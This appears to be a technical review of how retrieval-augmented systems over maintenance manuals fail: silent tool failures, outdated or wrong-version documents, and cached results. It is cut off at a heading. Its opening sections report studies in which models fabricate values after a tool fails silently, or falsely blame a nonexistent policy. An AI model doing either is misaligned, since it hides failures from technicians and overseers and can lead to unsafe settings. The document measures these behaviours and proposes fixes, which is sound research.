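A search tool can fail and still return a result marked as successful. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four models simulated business tools that returned empty, malformed or truncated results with a success code. In 56.6% of the valid responses, the models treated the result as real data. This count includes responses that reported finding no records without mentioning a possible fault. In maintenance, it is dangerous to answer "The manual lists no warnings for this job" when the search for warnings returned nothing because it broke.

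Adding a general instruction to protect privacy and data security raised the share of responses that blamed a nonexistent policy from 0.25% to 3.95%. These refusals don't give a wrong value, but they hide the search failure from the people who could fix it.

#### The 1,024-item test

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of this problem. They wrote 1,024 items across 16 fictional domains, including inventory, flights, medical results and device telemetry. Each item asks for an exact value that the model can't know from memory and can get only from a tool. The model must call the tool, which returns an unusable result however often the model retries. There are eight types of failure, with 128 items each. The correct response is to report that the lookup failed.

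In the main tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the responses and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro classified them. A response counted as dishonest, regardless of intent, if it gave a value without a warning or declined for a false reason. The main results cover 688 items. They exclude the other 336, which were requests outside the tool's stated purpose, because the model could truthfully decline them for that reason.

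When the prompt resembled those that companies deploy and told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, nearly all of them fabrications. With a neutral prompt without this instruction, the rate was 10.17%. The rate varied widely with the type of failure. Each rate in the table is based on 86 responses. The second column gives a rough equivalent for a manual search.

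| Tool result | In a manual search | Neutral prompt | Deployment-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted value | A restricted page with the value removed | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | Garbled text from a scan | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | A page from an expired edition | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Missing field | A table without the needed column | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | No passages | 5.8% | 8.1% |
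| Truncated result | A section that stops before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error, reported | An error message from the search | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout, reported | A message that the search took too long | 1.2% | 0.0% |

When the tool returned an error, the model almost always reported it. The model fabricated answers mainly when the tool reported success but returned no usable value. The 45.3% fabrication rate for redacted values is probably less alarming than it looks, because repeating the word "REDACTED" as the answer also counts as fabrication, and a technician would notice that. An invented number would be much harder to spot, but the published rates don't separate the two.

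Sethi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In all three, the deployment-style prompt produced 6 to 17 points more fabrication than the neutral one. They then tried the prompts that come with three software frameworks for building agents. The rate of dishonest responses was 12.06% with smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex and 24.67% with CrewAI, although they used a simpler test procedure for the last two. None of the nine frameworks they examined includes instructions for the model to follow when a tool fails.

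#### A status line before the answer

The remedy is a short addition to the prompt that requires the model to write a line before answering, giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and to choose FAILED if the tool did not return a usable value. This cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%, or from 97 responses to 6. Ninety-two responses improved and one got worse. Asking the model to verify the result without giving it a failure status to report only cut the rate to 6.54%. The status line seems to work because it gives the model something acceptable to write other than a value.

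The line also helped with the frameworks' own prompts, though less. The rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% for CrewAI on half the domains, from 13.4% to 3.6% for LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% for smolagents. More than 99% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports, while 46 to 49% of those that omitted the line were fabrications. Other software can read the status too, so a maintenance system could reasonably block any answer that lacks the line.

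The test used simulated tools and made every failure type equally common, so 14.10% is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The status line results come only from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a model from the same family classified the responses. People checked only 30 of those classifications. The most important gap is that every tool result was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly, so the test doesn't show how often the status line makes a model reject good results.

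### Empty and truncated manual sections

An empty manual section is the easier case to handle. The search software can check whether a result contains any text and return an error if it doesn't. Sethi and colleagues suggest this as a way to turn silent failures into reported ones. They haven't tested it, but it is worth trying because there were almost no dishonest responses after reported errors.

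The 3.5% rate for truncated results probably understates the danger of a truncated procedure. In the test, the result stopped before the value the question asked for, so the gap was obvious. A procedure that stops after step six of nine can look complete, as the GIA 63 installation did when the search missed the page with its caution. The model might well mark such a result OK because the steps it received are usable.

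The index should therefore record how many pages and steps each section has, so that software can compare those numbers with what the search returned. If they don't match, the software can fetch the rest or report an error. This check doesn't depend on the model noticing that something is missing.

### The cost of abstaining too often

A model can reduce its errors by abstaining more often, but this makes it more useful only up to a point. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 was notably good at abstaining when the evidence was insufficient, but also tended to abstain when it was sufficient. Testing only unanswerable questions would have missed the unnecessary abstentions.

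The same trade-off applies to the status line. Suppose 5% of manual searches return an unusable result marked as successful, and the line reduces fabrication by 13.2 percentage points, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With penalties of 20 and 1, the line lowers the average penalty by 0.05 × 0.132 × 19, or about 0.13 points per question. The benefit disappears if the line also makes the model reject more than about 13% of good results. If only 1% of searches fail this way, the limit is about 2.5%. A team could measure how many good results the line makes the model reject by running the prompt on a few hundred questions for which the search is known to work.

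The penalty for abstaining also varies with the situation. It is low if the technician has time to open the manual and the system links to the closest pages. It is higher for a ship's crew dealing with a failed fire pump, who may act on their own guess if the system gives them nothing. If the penalty for abstaining is 5 points instead of 1, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds 75%, rather than 95%. That would justify showing a less certain answer in an emergency, provided the crew can see that it is uncertain and which page it came from.

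## When the documentation is out of date or describes another version

A manual page can answer a question clearly and still be the wrong page to use, because the manufacturer has since revised it or wrote it for another machine. A model is unlikely to abstain in this case, since the text looks sufficient. Suppose the 2022 edition of a compressor manual sets the pressure switch at 10 bar, the 2025 edition lowers this to 8 bar, and the manual for a larger model gives 12 bar (all invented). Three different faults can then produce a wrong setting:

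| Fault | What the search returns | What the model may answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded document | The 2022 page | 10 bar |
| Mixed versions | Pages from both editions | 10 bar, with a citation to the 2025 edition |
| Wrong applicability | The current page for the larger model | 12 bar |

Deleting old editions would prevent the superseded and mixed answers, but not the answer for the larger model. It can also remove text that someone needs, such as last year's instructions for a machine that still runs last year's software.

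### Why a search returns the old edition

A revision often changes only one number on a page. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60. An embedding search can barely distinguish the two versions, as with the manuals for near-identical equipment models.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *HoH*. They compared snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and turned them into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. A keyword search over old and new articles put a current page in its top five for 87% of questions and an outdated page for 88%. When the search also ranked older pages lower, outdated pages appeared for only 50% of questions, but current pages appeared for only 70%, probably because newer articles on other subjects displaced some of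 them. With equipment, favouring recent text could return the manual for the newest model instead of the correct manual for an older one.

The replacement document may also be worded very differently from the question. In *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), a search about a software vulnerability found the original warning, which said that no fix existed. The release note announcing the fix ranked 420th among 2,300 documents because it used different words, and the system answered that the software was still vulnerable. A service bulletin that changes a setting could be just as hard to find if it refers only to a part number or a table in the manual.

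### When the model reads only outdated text

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested whether outdated text can make a model give up a correct answer. From dated official sources, they collected 317 reversals, or cases where the correct answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. The 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended four decades of judicial deference to US federal agencies is a reversal of this kind. Each item has a question, the current answer, the formerly correct answer and a short text supporting each answer.

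Their measure counts only the questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval:

P = (1/|E|) Σ 1[answer with outdated text ≠ current answer]

Here E is the set of those questions, and the term in the sum is 1 if the model no longer gives the current answer and 0 if it does. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly from memory, but gets 18 of those 60 wrong after reading outdated text. P is then 18/60, or 30%. The other 40 questions don't count because the model already got them wrong without retrieval.

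On the medical questions, Ahmed and colleagues varied how the prompt presented the outdated text to two small models.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B (53 questions) | Qwen2.5 7B (51 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Text with its year | 30% | 37% |
| Text labelled as the most current | 34% | 61% |
| Text with its year, plus an instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |
| Text labelled as the most current, plus the instruction | 66% | 76% |

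When models were given the text with its year, adding an instruction to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none. This instruction is sensible when the manual is current, but it roughly doubles the damage from an old edition.

Results also differed by subject. With the instruction and the false "most current" label, four open models lost 66 to 91% of their correct answers in medicine, 41 to 54% in platform policy, 20 to 62% in law and 17 to 35% in software. Larger models weren't consistently safer. In medicine, Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its correct answers, while the 8B version lost 66%.

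In a stress test, a single outdated text also overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had given correctly from memory. The same happened to 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in policy, though these samples are small. Newer models, which the test didn't include, may be more resistant.

When six models were given the current text for the 87 medical questions, they kept all their correct answers and corrected 97 to 100% of those they had got wrong or left unclear. Answering from memory wasn't a safe alternative, because the models' memory was often out of date too. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly answered all the questions on long-settled medical reversals but only 76% of those on recent ones.

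These results allow a rough estimate of how much outdated text a system can tolerate. Of the 87 medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 56 correctly from memory and 86 with the current text. It would answer about 19 correctly with the outdated text, assuming it stayed wrong on the questions it had already missed. If a share u of retrieved texts is outdated, retrieval beats memory when

86(1 − u) + 19u > 56

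which is true when u is below about 45%. GPT-5.5 answered 83 correctly from memory and kept only 9 of those answers. If it would also reach 86 with current text, its limit is about 4%. A model that already knows most of the answers therefore needs a much better maintained collection to benefit from it.

Ahmed and colleagues did not test equipment manuals. Software is the closest of their four subjects, and models were most resistant to outdated text there, perhaps because they know popular software well. The measure includes only questions the model first answers correctly without the retrieved text, so it would rarely cover obscure torque values. On those questions, the model would have little reason to doubt an old value. The retrieved texts were also short recommendations, whereas a full manual page might give the model more clues to its age or look more authoritative.

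### Why an end date helps more than a publication date

For 50 of the reversals, official sources showed when the old advice stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same old text twice, once with the question dated before the change and once with it dated after. A model that tracks whether the text is still valid should give the old answer before the change and the new one after it. The table shows the share of old answers to questions dated before the change minus the share for those dated after, so a perfect score is 1.

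| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

A publication date shows when a text appeared, but not whether it has been replaced. A 2019 manual may still be current in 2026, so a model given only those two dates needs other information to determine whether the manual is out of date. If the text comes with an end date of June 2024, the model only has to compare that date with the current one, which large models do well.

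Experiments on the internals of the two large models support this explanation. Copying the internal representation of the question's date from one prompt to the other strongly shifted the answer, while copying that of the publication date had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also contributed to ordinary date comparisons and to decisions about whether a number exceeded a threshold. However, the models in this test chose between two given answers, and technicians ask questions without listing possible answers.

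Asking the model to judge whether a text is out of date is less dependable. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical texts as superseded, but it also labelled 39 of the 87 current ones that way. When a separate prompt told it to follow the outdated text, it still lost 35 of 53 correct answers.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking recent documents higher in the search. They based half of each document's score on similarity and half on its year, then added a small bonus for wording about replacement. With correct dates, this lowered the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in law and medicine, but the rate stayed above 50% in every comparison. With incorrect dates, the search never selected the current document.

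### When old and current text arrive together

Adding the current page to the model's input helps, but the outdated page still causes errors. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on 10,000 of their questions. They gave the model the current date and the date each passage was last changed, and told it to prioritize the most recent information. The table compares inputs of three passages each, one of which always contained the current answer. The last column applies the earlier penalties of 20 and 1.

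| Model | Other two passages | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Both irrelevant | 93.0% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | One outdated | 81.1% | 4.7% | 14.1% | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both irrelevant | 89.4% | 5.6% | 4.9% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One outdated | 66.9% | 14.4% | 18.7% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Both irrelevant | 77.2% | 18.8% | 4.1% | 1.0 |
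| Qwen2.5 7B | One outdated | 54.5% | 25.7% | 19.9% | 4.2 |

Swapping one irrelevant passage for an outdated one at least tripled every model's expected loss. Adding more irrelevant passages did much less harm. Even with six, Llama 3.1 70B was wrong only 4.6% of the time.

Sorting the passages by date is not a general solution, because the best order depends on the model. Llama 3.1 70B was wrong 8.9% of the time with the newest passage first and 19.5% with the oldest first. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the newest passage last, when it was wrong 11.7% of the time, compared with 34.7% when the newest came first. A team that changes its model would need to test the order again.

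Recognising the current passage mattered more than recognising the outdated one. Llama 3.1 70B answered wrongly in 4% of cases when it correctly judged the status of both passages, 23% when it recognised only the current one, and 36% when it recognised only the outdated one. Knowing only that one passage was old gave it little help in choosing between them.

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, reports a similar range for facts that change, such as software settings. When the model had to answer, plain retrieval led it to give the outdated value in 15 to 40% of cases. Yadav's company makes a competing system that retires old values, so an independent test would be more convincing.

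An answer can also give the right value but cite the wrong edition, or present a future rule as if it already applied. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports both errors in a small test on building regulations. The system attributed a 7.5-metre limit to a 2019 edition that contains the same number, although a 2026 table now governs it. It also presented a 2026 rule for tall buildings as current without mentioning that it had not yet taken effect. When asked directly whether a provision was in force, the system answered correctly on both of the larger collections. Technicians usually ask for a setting without asking whether it is in force, so the software has to check the start date automatically.

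### Storing versions in a graph

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a search system that treats each version of a document as a separate object. The paper's example is a question about the stability of a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a platform for running programs. An ordinary search returned text from versions 14.21.3, 15.14.0 and 16.20.2, which described the function differently, and the model could not identify the correct description.

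Their system avoids this by building a graph with five levels: categories, documents, versions, the text of each version, and the changes between versions. It builds the graph in five steps:

1. A language model reads the first pages of each file and extracts the title, version and document type.
2. The software groups files that are versions of the same document and assigns them to categories.
3. It creates the graph and links each version to the next.
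4. It cuts the text into passages of 512 tokens and stores their embeddings, each labelled with its version.
5. It takes changes from published change logs, or compares neighbouring versions and has a language model describe the differences.

A language model first classifies each question as a request for content, a list of versions or a change, and extracts any document name and version from it. For a content question, the software searches only the passages from the right version. For a list of versions, it follows the links in the graph, and for a change, it looks up the stored descriptions. A language model then writes the answer from the results.

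Huwiler and colleagues compared this with plain retrieval and GraphRAG, which has a language model extract entities and their relationships from the text and then searches the resulting graph. They wrote 100 questions about 34 software documents. These are the percentages correct with DeepSeek-R1 70B:

| Questions | Number | Plain retrieval | GraphRAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 60 | 77 | 70 | 93 |
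| Lists and details of versions | 20 | 35 | 80 | 100 |
| Changes between versions | 20 | 25 | 30 | 70 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 64 | 90 |

Almost all of the improvement on content questions came from the 20 that name a version. Plain retrieval answered 11 of these correctly, and VersionRAG answered all 20. On the other 40 content questions, the totals imply scores of 35 for plain retrieval and 36 for VersionRAG, so tracking versions made little difference to ordinary search.

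A technician might want to know whether a torque value has changed since the last service. VersionRAG was less reliable on questions about changes than on other kinds of question. When no change log recorded the change, it answered only 6 of 10 correctly, though the two other systems each answered at most 1. Comparing two editions of a specification table cell by cell would probably be safer than relying on a model's description of the differences.

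The system also depends on a capable language model. With Llama 3 8B, it answered 55% of questions correctly, only 8 points more than plain retrieval. The system looks for the version on the first pages and may fail if the version appears only in the file name or is a date instead of a number. Many manuals print the edition on the cover, which should help, but a separate service bulletin may not.

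### Leaving old versions out of the index

A simpler approach is to index only approved, current documents. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContextNest* with a small, invented collection of company documents. They wrote outdated versions of three runbooks (step-by-step operating instructions for software), two standards and one record of a design decision. Each outdated version contradicted the current one on five facts, which gave 30 questions.

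Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question using the results of three kinds of search, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers. The paper's method, which selects published documents by tags, scored 97%. A keyword search that included old versions of documents scored 93%, and the same search without them scored 90%. The test had 30 questions, so the scores correspond to 29, 28 and 27 correct answers, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

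The overall scores don't show any harm from the outdated documents, since the keyword search did slightly better with them included. But when asked which error format the company's software interfaces use, the model confidently described the retired format because the search had found the old standard. In an error unrelated to versions, neither keyword search found the runbook that defines the most severe type of incident. Using the tags for runbooks and incidents did find it, but in a real system someone or something would have to choose the right tags for each question.

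Sulpovar and colleagues warn against reading too much into these scores. Sulpovar's company also makes the product. The design is still useful for manuals. Each document has a status and a version number, and the search excludes drafts. A link can point either to the latest version or to the version that was current at a fixed point in the collection's history. A technician needs the latest applicable version, while an accident investigator needs the one the technician saw.

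### Current text for another model or release

A retrieved page can be current but belong to other equipment, and removing superseded documents doesn't prevent this. In the ship manuals that Rossi and colleagues studied, different documents contain troubleshooting procedures for components that share the name "E/pump", so an operator who searches for that name could follow the wrong procedure. In online shopping, *RPTune* (2026) found that 8.1% of a search system's errors were the right product in the wrong variant. At one merchant, the share was 27.2%.

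The best measurements come from software libraries, where researchers can test an answer by running it. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 programming tasks, each requiring code that works with a stated version of a Python library. In one task, GPT-4o-mini set a chart's smoothing with an option that the requested version no longer accepted.

GPT-4.1 solved 48.5% of the coding tasks from memory and 58.5% with retrieved documentation. The models had probably seen most of these software versions in training, so their difficulty was producing the right one. The search found only about half of the needed documents, and a better search might have helped more. Letting GPT-4.1 see the error messages from a trial run and try again raised its score to 63.4%, more than the documentation did. Trial and error is safe for testing code but not for a tank's pressure setting,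 where a wrong value could exceed the tank's limit.

To prevent this fault, the system has to check whether each document applies to the machine in question. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that makes a similar check on about 73,000 Chinese government documents. It records each document's issuer, dates, region and type of applicant, and excludes documents that don't apply before ranking the rest. On 200 questions, it scored 97.7 out of 100, compared with 88.1 for Google's hosted file search.

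The 9.6-point gap probably overstates what the filter contributes. The two systems also used different language models and indexes, and the operator ran the test on its own product. Google's service scored zero on six empty answers and two without citations, and these eight zeros account for about 4 of the 9.6 points. Another seven of its answers cited sources but were wrong, and Wang and colleagues don't trace how many of these errors came from documentation for the wrong version or region.

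### A worked record for one procedure

The results from Ahmed and colleagues suggest that every procedure should have an explicit end of validity, once one is known. Wang and colleagues give three reasons to store this in separate fields rather than in a line of text such as "replaced by revision D". A model may not use the line if another passage matches the question better. The old document is usually already indexed when its replacement appears, so changing the text means recomputing its embeddings, while changing a field takes one small update. A single line is also a poor way to describe a revision that replaces only part of a document.

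For the invented compressor, here called the K200, the records for setting the pressure switch could look like this:

| Field | Revision C | Revision D |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 10 bar | 8 bar |
| Model | K200 | K200 |
| Serial range | 1000–4999 | 1000–4999 |
| Controller software | 2.0–2.9 | 2.0–2.9 |
| Valid from | 1 March 2022 | 1 July 2025 |
| Valid until | 30 June 2025 | No end date set |
| Replaced by | Revision D | None |

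Suppose a technician asks for the setting on 5 December 2026, for a K200 with serial number 3120 and software 2.4. The software keeps a record only if the model, serial number and software version match and

valid from ≤ date of the work ≤ valid until

where a record without an end date passes the second comparison. Revision C fails because it expired in June 2025. Revision D passes, and the model sees only the 8-bar page, however closely the old page matches the question. The manual for the larger compressor fails on the model name.

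If the serial number is 5200, neither record applies, and the system should report that it has no instruction for that serial number rather than offer the closest match. If the technician doesn't give a serial number, the system should prompt for it. *TelcoAI* (2026) describes a search system for telecom standards that extracts such details from the question. For equipment, the rating plate or the controller is a better source, because people often leave these details out of their questions.

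The "replaced by" field also helps find replacements that a search would miss. If the search finds Revision C, the software can follow the link to Revision D even if the two texts use different words. But a newer release doesn't always replace an older one. When controller software 3.0 comes out with its own instructions, Revision D remains correct for machines that still run 2.4. Ending Revision D's validity on the release date would leave those machines with no instructions.

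*post-graph-rag* (2026), a system that stores facts with validity periods, treats a fact with no stated period as valid at all times. This is reasonable for general text, but a blank field in a maintenance record may only mean that nobody checked. The record should therefore distinguish "no end date set" from "unknown". At the earlier penalties, even a page that is certain to give the right answer if it applies is worth using only if it is at least 95% likely to apply.

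A wrong entry can also hide the correct page. Wang and colleagues have people review the fields that their software extracts. Their system excludes a document only when the extraction is sufficiently certain, and otherwise uses the field only to adjust the ranking. For a pressure limit, holding the page back until someone has confirmed that it applies would be safer. The software also has to check that a record is still valid each time it reads it, because a copy made before a revision can remain in storage afterward. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) argues for the same check on agents' stored memories.

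## Storing and reusing retrieved text

If ten technicians ask about the same compressor, a RAG system searches the same manual and reads the same pages ten times, often writing the same answer. A cache stores earlier results so that the system can skip some of that work. But a stored result may come from an old revision of the manual, or the system may reuse it for a question it doesn't fit.

| What the system stores | What it can skip | How it goes wrong |
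|---|---|---|
| Passage text or search results | Searching or downloading | The manufacturer has since revised the page |
| The model's internal state after reading the text | Reading the text again | The state reflects old text, or misses how passages relate |
| A finished answer | Searching, reading and writing | The new question is about another machine or revision |
| An agent's notes on the manual | Rereading and reasoning | The notes omit a condition or are out of date |

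The caching studies discussed here used web searches, chat prompts and questions about general facts, not equipment manuals. Their speed measurements probably apply to manuals better than their error rates do, because speed depends mostly on the hardware and the length of the text.

### How often a stored passage is outdated

The simplest cache is a local copy of the manual that the system refreshes at a fixed interval T. Suppose revisions arrive at random at an average rate r. When the copy has age t, the chance that at least one revision has appeared since the last refresh is 1 − e^(−rt). If technicians read the copy at a steady rate, every age from 0 to T is equally likely, so the share of outdated reads is the average of that chance:

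share outdated = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−rt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

For short intervals this is close to rT/2, because the copy is on average half an interval old. With four revisions a year, the formula gives:

| Refresh interval | Outdated reads |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 36% |
| 30 days | 15% |
| 7 days | 3.7% |
| 1 day | 0.5% |

If every outdated read led to a wrong answer, an otherwise perfect system would need to refresh its stored text about every nine days to stay 95% accurate. But a revision rarely changes every page. If each revision changes one page in twenty, a typical page changes 0.2 times a year, and refreshing every 30 days leaves only 0.8% of reads outdated. The true figure may be higher, since manufacturers tend to revise the pages that caused problems, and technicians may consult those pages more often.

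Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) used the same exponential model for web pages in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*. They fetched pages for about 8,000 questions, and again after 1, 12 and 24 hours and 7 days. The time in which half the pages changed was 16 days for company and policy facts and 3 hours for prices and live scores. Under the same model, the figure for a manual with four revisions a year would be about 63 days.

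The model is only approximate. When Mansoor and colleagues fitted it to changes in the first hour and tested it at 24 hours, 3.3% of reused results came from pages that had changed, compared with 1.4% when they fitted and tested it on the same data. They explain that a single rate can't describe both quick and slow changes. But a language model judged that only 34.3% of page changes would make a stored answer wrong.

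Their system keeps separate stores for answers, lists of search results and page text. It reuses an item only if the estimated risk that the item is outdated is at most 10% for an answer, 20% for a list or 35% for page text. In a simulation at 24 hours, a version with a learned risk estimate avoided 97% of searches, and 0.1% of its reused results were outdated. A cache with a fixed time limit for each type of question avoided 72% of searches, and 14.9% of its reused results were outdated. However, the learned version reused far fewer results on two other sets of questions.

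Limits of 10 to 35% are much too loose for a pressure setting, and a system that retrieves from equipment manuals doesn't need to rely on such estimates. On the open web, only 11.3% of servers confirmed that a page was unchanged when the system checked, but a company that controls its own documents can compare revision numbers every time the system reads one.

*QVCache* (2026) describes a store of search results that a system reuses for similar questions, because such questions tend to retrieve many of the same passages. If two compressors are nearly identical, the system could reuse pages for the wrong one. It should therefore check that stored results apply to the machine in question before reusing them, just as it would with new results.

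### Storing what the model has already read

When a model reads its input, every layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to draw information from that token. Together these lists form the key-value cache. The model must compute them for the entire input before writing its first word. *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading the input took 95.5% of the total time on a set of questions with an average input of 17,000 tokens and answers of fewer than 5.

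A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it. If two inputs begin with the same text, the model can reuse the stored keys and values for that part without changing the answer. *RAGCache* (2024) applied this to retrieved passages and produced the first word up to 4 times sooner than a standard system. But the matching text must start at the first token and have no gaps. Five passages can appear in 120 orders, so two questions that retrieve the same five may share little or no text at the beginning.

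An alternative is to load the entire manual in advance and add only the question. *Don't Do RAG* (2024) proposed this method, called cache-augmented generation, for collections small enough to fit in the model's input. Loading the whole manual removes the risk that a search misses the page with the caution. It doesn't help the model choose between two variants in the same manual, and the model may still overlook a detail in such a long text.

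The stored state is also large. *SIFT* (2026) gives its size per token as

bytes = 2 × L × K × d × 2

where L is the number of layers, K is the number of key-value heads (parallel parts of a layer that each store their own keys and values) and d is the length of each list. The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last is the number of bytes per number. With 32 layers, 8 heads and lists of 128 numbers, one token takes about 131 kilobytes. At an assumed 500 tokens a page, a 30-page appliance manual would take about 2 gigabytes, and the 961-page Cessna manual about 63.

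For a collection of 88 million short passages, storing the computed data for the most popular fifth would take about 268 terabytes, according to *SIFT*. That much data has to go on disks, and loading it from there can take longer than computing it again.

A preloaded manual also becomes outdated, because later updates have no effect until someone rebuilds the cache (*Enhancing Cache-Augmented Generation (CAG) with Adaptive Contextual Compression for Scalable Knowledge Integration*, 2025). An operator could therefore replace the file in the document collection and still get answers from the old edition.

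### Joining passages that the model read separately

A system can have the model read each passage separately, store the results and join them when a question arrives, so that passages can be reused in any order. This is fast, but each passage's stored state does not reflect the passages before it. *CacheBlend* (Yao, Ray and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how many more World Cup goals Messi scored than Ronaldo, with each player's record in its own passage. The model answered correctly when it read the passages together, but with the joined states it rambled and never gave the right answer. A maintenance question could fail in the same way if a torque value is in one passage and the condition for using it is in another.

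CacheBlend reduces the loss by recomputing the state of a small share of tokens, typically under 15%, taking the preceding passages into account. In the original paper's tests, it produced the first word 2.2 to 3.3 times sooner without a noticeable loss of quality. Later tests were much less favourable, with *SIFT* reporting accuracy losses of up to 73% on some tasks.

*CacheWeave* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem on questions that combine facts from several passages. Qwen3-4B scored 80.0 when it read everything together, 2.5 with joined states, and 64.5 after CacheBlend recomputed 20% of the tokens. On a retrieval task, which is closer to looking up settings, one model's score fell from its normal 88.6 to 26.6 with CacheBlend, and another's fell from 93.5 to 17.9.

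Newer systems choose more carefully which tokens to recompute. FusionRAG, built by Wang, Xie and colleagues, prepares each passage together with similar ones, then recomputes the tokens that matter most to the question. CacheWeave first trains the model to work with joined states, then trains a second component to choose which blocks of text to recompute.

| System | Tokens recomputed | First word arrives | Accuracy compared with normal reading |
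|---|---|---|---|
| RAGCache | All after the shared beginning | Up to 4 times sooner | Same |
| CacheBlend | Under 15% | 2.2–3.3 times sooner | Close in its own tests, much lower in some later ones |
| FusionRAG | 15% | 2.7–3.9 times sooner | At least 80% of the lost score recovered in 12 of 20 tests |
| CacheWeave | 5% | Up to 16.1 times sooner | 1.6% lower on average, 8.3% at worst |

The speeds come from different models, hardware and input lengths, so they don't show which system is fastest. FusionRAG can be up to 9.4 times faster than normal reading, but only if it recomputes nothing.

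CacheWeave's average relative loss of 1.6% matters for equipment. If a system is right 95% of the time, that loss adds about 1.5 wrong answers per hundred questions. With the earlier penalty of 20 points for a wrong answer, the added errors lower the score by 0.3 points per question to save a few seconds, which a technician about to set a pressure switch can probably spare.

Using fewer, longer passages should reduce the problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DARIC*, compared joined states with normal ones, with the same input divided into 1 to 20 separate passages. The difference grew with the number of passages and was largest at the start of each passage and in passages near the end of the input. This is another reason to store a procedure and its cautions as one unit.

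### Changing one value in a stored state

When a revision changes a single number, updating only that number's keys and values can fail. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) shows why. In one test, the text said to cancel an order only if its status was "pending", and the status then changed to "shipped". After an update to the status alone, the model still acted on the old status. It had already stored its conclusion in the states of later tokens while reading the original text, and the status's own state accounted for less than 1% of the decision.

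Adding the correction as a line at the end of the input fixed the error. Updating only the status also worked with an 8-billion-parameter model if the model reasoned step by step before answering.

Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, edited texts of about 5,000 tokens and tested partial updates to the model's stored state. Without an update, the old state led to the wrong answer in more than 98.8% of cases. In the harder version of the test, the edit changed which row of a table held the answer but not the table itself. Recomputing the edited words and the next 32 tokens produced the new answer in 95 to 100% of cases when the table came directly after the edit. When the table came 250 tokens later, the same update recovered only 1 to 9% of the model's shift towards the new answer.

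Partial updates were 13 to 21 times faster than rereading the text, which is useful for data that changes with every request. But a manual that changes four times a year needs only four full rebuilds, and a changed limit may affect a table on the next page or a warning in another chapter. It is therefore safer to delete the whole stored state and have the model read the new edition.

### Reusing finished answers

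Reusing a finished answer saves the most time because the system doesn't have to run the model at all. A semantic cache reuses answers for questions with similar meanings. It computes an embedding for each new question, finds the earlier question with the most similar embedding, and returns the stored answer if the similarity meets a threshold. For example, someone who asks "What is the capital of Canada?" can get the answer stored for "Which city is Canada's capital?"

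Now suppose the cache has an answer to "What pressure do I set on the K200?" and two new questions arrive (the similarities are invented):

| New question | Similarity | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|
| What pressure do I set on the K300? | 0.97 | No |
| Correct value for the K200 pressure switch? | 0.88 | Yes |

A threshold of 0.85 accepts both questions, and one of 0.98 rejects both. No threshold accepts only the right one, because embeddings don't reliably distinguish model names or fault codes. Mansoor and colleagues collected 20 pairs of this kind, such as questions about the price of an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 16 Pro. All 20 passed the similarity check. A second check, for names that appear in only one of the two questions, blocked 15 of the pairs.

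#### Limiting the error rate

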